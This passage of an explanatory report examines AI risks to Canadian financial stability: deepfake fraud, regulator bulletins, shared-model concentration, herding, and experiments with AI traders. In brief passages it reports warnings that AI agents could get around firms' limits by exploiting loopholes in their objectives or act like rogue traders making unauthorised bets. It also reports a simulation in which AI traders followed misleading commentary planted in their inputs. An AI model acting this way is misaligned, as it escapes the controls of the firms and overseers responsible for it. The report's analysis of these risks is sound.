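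It's hard to say how much money AI-enabled fraud costs. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in April 2025 that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years, but the total could still be small if there were few to begin with. There is no reliable total for Canada. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that 90% to 95% of fraud goes unreported, which would mean there are 10 to 20 actual cases for each reported one. Victims also often can't tell whether the criminal used AI.

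Even large losses from fraud wouldn't necessarily threaten the financial system. For example, a bank with $100 billion of deposits and a yearly profit of $1 billion would lose 5% of that profit if criminals stole $50 million from its customers and it refunded them in full. If it didn't refund them, the theft could ruin some of the victims without endangering the bank.

A lie about the bank itself could do far more damage. FIFAI II participants warned that deepfakes and automated accounts could spread false claims about a bank's solvency. If a fake video of the chief executive admitting to huge losses persuaded customers to withdraw 15% of the bank's $100 billion in deposits, it would have to pay out $15 billion. With only $10 billion in cash, it would have to borrow the other $5 billion or sell assets quickly. If people then started to doubt similar banks, the problem would spread beyond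 one institution.

A bank run set off by a false claim is less likely than it sounds, because deposit insurance gives most households little reason to run and the Bank of Canada can lend to a solvent bank that is short of cash. The claim would also have to convince large depositors, who can usually call the bank and ask. It would be more dangerous if the bank were already in some difficulty, or if a cyber attack had taken down its website and phone lines.

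Macklem has said little about AI-enabled fraud. He warned in 2024 that AI could speed up bank runs, but did not connect this to faked videos or false rumours. His reported remarks on Mythos were about software flaws, and the remarks Kurtenbach reported from Bangkok were about jobs.

### From advice towards minimum standards

OSFI has done most of the visible work in Canada since the April meeting. On 29 April it emailed its bulletin on frontier AI to the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers. In the email, OSFI named Mythos and warned that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Reuters later obtained a partly redacted copy through an access-to-information request.

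On 13 July, after questions from Reuters, OSFI published a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mostly about the risks of firms' own AI systems. Its advice on defence is to use advanced models to decide which flaws to fix first and to speed up the repairs, and to keep manual procedures ready in case an AI system fails. Both bulletins explain how to apply existing guidelines and don't add new rules.

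The federal government included a ban on cryptocurrency cash machines in its spring fiscal update, as part of its plans against financial crime. Fraudsters often tell victims to pay through these machines, so a ban would make it harder for them to collect the money, whether or not they had used AI.

In *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*, Chouiekh (2026) reported that by October, OSFI Superintendent Peter Routledge was considering an AI "safety code" with minimum standards for banks, after a largely hands-off approach. Routledge called the situation "frightening", pointing to Mythos and other models that criminals could use, and to AI agents that work with little human oversight. He still thought that Canadian banks were generally prepared, though some more than others, and wanted a minimum level of resilience so that one bank's weaknesses would not spread to the rest.

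The next day, OSFI published a risk update on how frontier AI can worsen cyber, technology and supplier risks. The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026) reported that OSFI called on institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing.

A safety code would address Routledge's concern about differences between banks, but it would affect the payments supplier in the example above only indirectly, through what banks demand of it. In October there was no draft or approved timetable, and OSFI was still looking to hire more AI specialists. Routledge said consultation could begin as early as spring, in the last months of Macklem's term.

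## Financial firms' own use of AI: few suppliers, similar models and herding

Ordinary use of AI by banks, insurers and funds could also cause trouble, even without an attacker. Macklem raised this risk first, in his September 2024 speech, but it gets the least attention in the 2026 FSR. A supplier that many firms depend on could stop working, a model that many firms use could make a mistake, or similar trading systems could all sell at once.

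### How one failure reaches many firms

Third-party dependence is the simplest of these problems. Suppose a bank checks payments for fraud with an AI model rented from an outside company. When the model is unavailable, the bank must delay payments or let them through unchecked. If ten banks rent from the same company, all ten face that choice at the same time. Collins (2026), in *AI and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions*, describes a growing dependence on AI systems and on a few American-owned cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet.

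A backup supplier helps less if it and the main supplier rely on the same company. Suppose a bank's main supplier and its backup are each out of service 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, they are down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each supplier's outages come from a cloud company they share, they are down together for at least 44 hours a year.

Model concentration can do harm even when every system is running. Suppose ten banks each have an independent 5% chance of badly misjudging whether a certain type of business loan is safe. The chance that all ten do so is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on the same model, and it makes that mistake 5% of the time, the chance is 5%.

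The average number of banks in error is the same either way. With separate judgements, there is a 40% chance that at least one bank gets it wrong, but usually only one or two do, and the others can keep lending. With the shared model, there is a 5% chance that every bank gets it wrong at once, and otherwise none does.

Now suppose the shared model is better and errs only 1% of the time. Each bank is safer than it was on its own, so each has a good reason to buy the model. But the chance that all ten err together is also 1%, about 100 billion times higher than with separate judgements.

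Real banks fall somewhere between making independent errors and making identical ones. Bankers were never fully independent, because they read the same news and copied each other's lending long before AI. Banks that buy the same model also give it different data and have their own staff check the results. But even partly shared errors make it much more likely that all the banks will err together than if their errors were independent. If the model's errors cause all ten banks to err 2% of the time, and each bank's own mistakes bring its total error rate to 5%, all ten will still err together about 2% of the time.

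AI models can be surprisingly alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI trading systems, cites research on a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. The research found that ten AI forecasters in that market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Herding can result from individually sensible decisions. A fund that sells when prices start to fall is being careful, but if a hundred funds have AI systems that react the same way, their sales push prices down further and can force funds that have borrowed to sell too. Much simpler programs can have the same effect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value.

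### How Canadian firms use AI

The Bank of Canada asked firms about AI in its 2026 Financial System Survey, a yearly survey of senior risk-management experts at banks, pension funds, investment managers and other financial firms. It received 54 responses in February and March.

Nearly all respondents said their organisations use AI, mostly in limited or moderate ways. Typical uses are extracting data from financial documents, summarising news and research, and automating paperwork. Respondents generally use AI to speed up existing tasks and don't let it replace human judgment or fully automate critical decisions, because a mistake could cost them money, lead to court action or damage their reputation.

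This limits the danger for now, because a model that summarises the news can mislead an analyst but can't sell assets itself. But respondents plan to use AI more for researching and managing investments over the next two years, which would bring it closer to trading decisions.

Some obstacles may slow firms down. Among respondents, 58% cited difficulty fitting AI into their existing systems and 56% cited a shortage of skills, a difference of about one respondent. A third were worried about data security and privacy, and 31% about high costs. The skills shortage helps financial stability by delaying risky uses of AI, but it also leaves fewer people who can spot a model's mistakes. Respondents also said that firms lack robust backup plans for when AI systems fail.

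Respondents generally saw AI more as something that could worsen existing weaknesses in the financial system than as a risk of its own. The 2026 FSR gives a seemingly stronger warning, listing AI as one of three key risks, mostly because it covers more than the survey. The survey was about how the use of AI could endanger the system, while the Council's key risk also includes data-centre debt, expensive AI shares and cyber attacks, all of which could hurt a firm that doesn't use AI. Respondents also answered before Mythos made cyber attacks more pressing.

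The Bank of Canada's 2026 FSR has a clearer gap on similar models. It discusses shared vendors, mainly as targets for cyber attacks, but doesn't mention shared models or herding by AI systems. Respondents mentioned the risk of shared mistakes if institutions use similar models. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella body for the country's provincial and territorial securities regulators, also warned that reliance on a few AI models could make markets more volatile and affect how easily investors can trade, according to Benefits Canada. The Council didn't explain the omission. It may have thought these risks were still some way off, given how cautiously firms were using AI.

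### The workshop of October 2025

The Bank had heard about these risks by then. In 2025 it co-sponsored the second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence (FIFAI II), which held four workshops on cyber security, financial crime, financial stability and consumer protection. More than 170 people took part. The first forum, which began in 2022, had focused on the risks inside firms that develop and use AI.

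The workshop on financial stability took place on 29 October 2025, the same day that Macklem told reporters the AI boom was in full flight. The Bank hosted it with OSFI, the federal finance department and the Global Risk Institute, a Toronto non-profit that studies financial risk. OSFI reported that over 50 experts from financial firms, regulators, universities and other businesses attended. Most agreed that AI could increase risks to financial stability unless firms and authorities took steps to limit them.

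On suppliers, where each participant could choose two options, 52% favoured new legislation to regulate companies that provide AI to financial firms, 44% favoured common testing and certification, and only 27% chose moving AI models to alternative suppliers. Participants generally thought that firms should be free to choose their own suppliers. The participating financial firms had some stake in this result, because they are responsible for services they buy but don't control, and regulating the suppliers would shift part of that responsibility.

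Participants thought AI could worsen short-term price swings, particularly in shares and exchange-traded derivatives. They were less united on herding. Some said existing controls make it unlikely, and Canadian institutions have built their own trading models, which should help them avoid all making the same trades. Unregulated newcomers might adopt complex AI tools faster and have weaker controls.

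Participants worried most about AI agents. When asked what contributes most to risk to the financial system, 44% chose autonomous AI that influences markets, while 32% chose reliance on a few suppliers. They compared an agent to a rogue trader, an employee who makes large unauthorised bets. A keynote speaker warned that agents may get around a firm's limits by exploiting loopholes in how their objectives are defined.

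Agents carry out tasks in several steps, so their errors also build up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Agents could make bank deposits less stable too. A company's finance staff might take days to move its cash after a worrying news story. An agent could move it almost at once, and agents at other companies may be reacting to the same story.

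Participants were concerned that people who lose their jobs to AI, and businesses that lose customers to it, may stop repaying their debts. Banks can't offset these loan losses with gains from borrowers who benefit from AI, because a borrower whose income doubles still pays the same interest. Some participants considered such losses the most likely way for AI to cause a serious shock to the financial system.

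Macklem had already raised two of these points, herding and reliance on a few suppliers, in his 2024 speech. He also said that AI could destroy more jobs than it creates, but he did not connect this to banks' loan losses. He did not warn that many firms might depend on the same faulty model, discuss AI agents or call for the regulation of suppliers.

The final FIFAI II report, published by OSFI, recommends that firms include economic disruption from AI in their stress tests and have people approve high-impact decisions. It also recommends that firms develop trading models in-house and have "kill switches" that can stop a system instantly. For suppliers, it proposes stricter contracts, uniform disclosure and certification, but it does not repeat the workshop majority's call for legislation.

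One of its proposals, a shared inventory of approved suppliers, would save each firm some checking but could also steer more firms towards the same few companies. Many participants were at least as worried about falling behind, and one said, "The biggest risk is not doing enough."

### Do AI traders herd?

AI could plausibly make markets calmer. People panic and copy each other, and a program that sticks to the evidence might not. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this at the US Federal Reserve. They repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four AI models.

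In the experiment, traders bought or sold an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader got a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders did. Herding here means ignoring the hint and following the crowd. In the first version, the best choice was always to follow the hint. The AI traders fully did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, where prices responded more slowly to trades, the figures were 97% and 51%. The AI traders disregarded their hints in fewer than 10% of decisions, and when they traded in those cases, they went against the crowd.

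This independence wasn't always wise. At one point, after a series of sales had lowered the price to 15.52, two AI traders chose to buy even on a bad hint. One gave the reasoning that a bad hint still leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, which makes it worth 30 on average. This reasoning left out what the other traders' sales implied about their hints. When Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions in the second version. Firms that adapt AI models for trading will presumably want them to maximise profits too, so some herding could return.

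A test with colours gave a small example of the risk from model concentration. The test reversed the usual meanings, so that red stood for a good hint and green for a bad one, and one of the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got every decision wrong. In a market made up only of copies of that model, no participant would have corrected the mistake. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the reversed colours well, so this flaw may disappear as models improve.

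The main experiment provides little evidence about model concentration, because each trader received a separate hint. Real firms often buy the same data and read the same news, so their systems could make the same trade without copying one another. Hansen and Lee said they had left the effects of shared models to later research. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices close to an asset's true value, with weaker bubbles than people tend to produce, but their results were also more alike than people's.

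Ross and colleagues at MIT and Harvard studied this similarity. They gave seven AI models 64 market situations and compared the part of each model's decisions that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. The more capable two models were, the more alike they behaved. Being made by the same company had no significant effect. Averaging decisions across any number of models could remove only about half of this unexplained variation.

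They then simulated a market in which AI models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI models had sound information, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew.

Next, every AI trader received the same false commentary, which said the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was generic and mixed.

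The comparison is a bit unfair to AI, because the random traders didn't read the misleading commentary. The commentary also instructed the AI traders to use the lower value. Human traders might have done just as badly, but Ross and colleagues didn't test any. Their market had only one asset and no sceptical investors who could profit by correcting the price. The result shows that similar AI traders can make serious mistakes together when their information is bad, but not how often this would happen in a real market.

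### Better risk management and its limits

AI can also help a firm manage its own risks, for example by detecting unusual trades or early signs of stress. If most trouble starts inside individual firms, this benefit could easily outweigh the harm from shared models.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that such improvements can't remove the shared part of the risk. In their mathematical model, many AI agents run on one underlying AI model, and some risk remains however many agents there are. Because monitoring and later correction don't remove it, Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Lee also co-wrote the more reassuring Federal Reserve experiment.

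Nagaraj and Lee's strongest results concern irreversible harm and assume that no review can stop the harmful action in time. This doesn't fit all of finance, because an exchange can pause trading and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. Their numbers are also illustrative and don't come from real firms. If Ross and colleagues are right that capable models from different companies behave alike, using several suppliers would reduce the risk less than Nagaraj and Lee's advice suggests.

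### What the authorities can require of suppliers

Participants in the October workshop suggested Britain's 2024 rules on critical third parties as a model for Canada. The British Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and the Bank of England and the other financial regulators can then directly set standards for its services.

Most AI and cloud companies are outside financial regulation, so Canadian authorities have to work mainly through the financial firms that buy their services. OSFI can require a bank to manage the risks from its suppliers and prepare for their failure. According to the final FIFAI II report, even Canada's largest institutions may have little say over contract terms or how quickly a big supplier fixes a problem. They often don't know what data a supplier used to train its model, or which other companies it relies on. A British-style regime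 would probably need legislation, so neither Macklem nor OSFI could create one alone.

Such a regime would help most with outages. It would help less with shared errors, because a supplier could meet every reliability standard and still sell ten banks a model that makes the same mistake at each of them. To notice this in time, the authorities would have to know which firms use which models for which decisions. Workshop participants suggested that supervisors could use AI to map which institutions depend on which suppliers.
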